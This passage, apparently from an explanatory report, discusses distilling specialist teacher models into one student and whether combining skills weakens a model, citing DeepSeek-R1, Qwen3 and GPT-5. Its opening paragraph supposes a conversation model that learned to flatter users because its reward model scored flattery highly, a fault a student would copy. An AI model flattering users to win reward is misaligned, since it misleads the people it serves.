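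Teachers can also pass on their faults. If a conversation specialist learned to flatter users because its reward model scored flattery highly, it will assign high probability to flattering text, and the student will imitate it. When the verifiers are off, as in *Motif 3*, the loss does not distinguish a teacher's skills from its faults. A student that perfectly matches a mathematics specialist will also be no more varied than the specialist, and will repeat its most common solution just as often.

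Choosing one teacher per prompt also causes a problem because some requests span more than one domain. Someone who asks for a tactful explanation of why their program crashes needs both a correct diagnosis and a kind tone. A coding specialist may handle the tone poorly, while a conversation specialist may misdiagnose the crash.

### Developers' statements about writing

Guo and colleagues, who developed DeepSeek-R1-Zero, write that its narrow focus on reasoning limited its performance in writing and open-domain question answering. Partly for this reason, they added general data and preference rewards when training DeepSeek-R1. They had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so they also relied on human annotators to create examples.

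Product decisions also suggest that combining abilities in one model can weaken performance. According to Wang and colleagues, Alibaba first released its Qwen3 models as single models that could answer either directly or after long reasoning, then went back to separate versions. The dedicated reasoning versions were significantly better at reasoning than the combined ones. OpenAI explored a related arrangement for GPT-5, which sends requests to either a standard model or a reasoning model. But combining abilities doesn't always weaken reasoning. Nvidia's combined 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well on reasoning as its dedicated counterpart.

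Such statements and decisions do not isolate the reward as the cause, because R1-Zero also differed from R1 in its prompts, its lack of SFT and the length of its training. R1-Zero scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, while Dev1 scored 50.1 after SFT on a few thousand conversations, before DeepSeek had used any preference reward. Much of R1-Zero's weakness in chat may therefore have come from training without examples of good replies.
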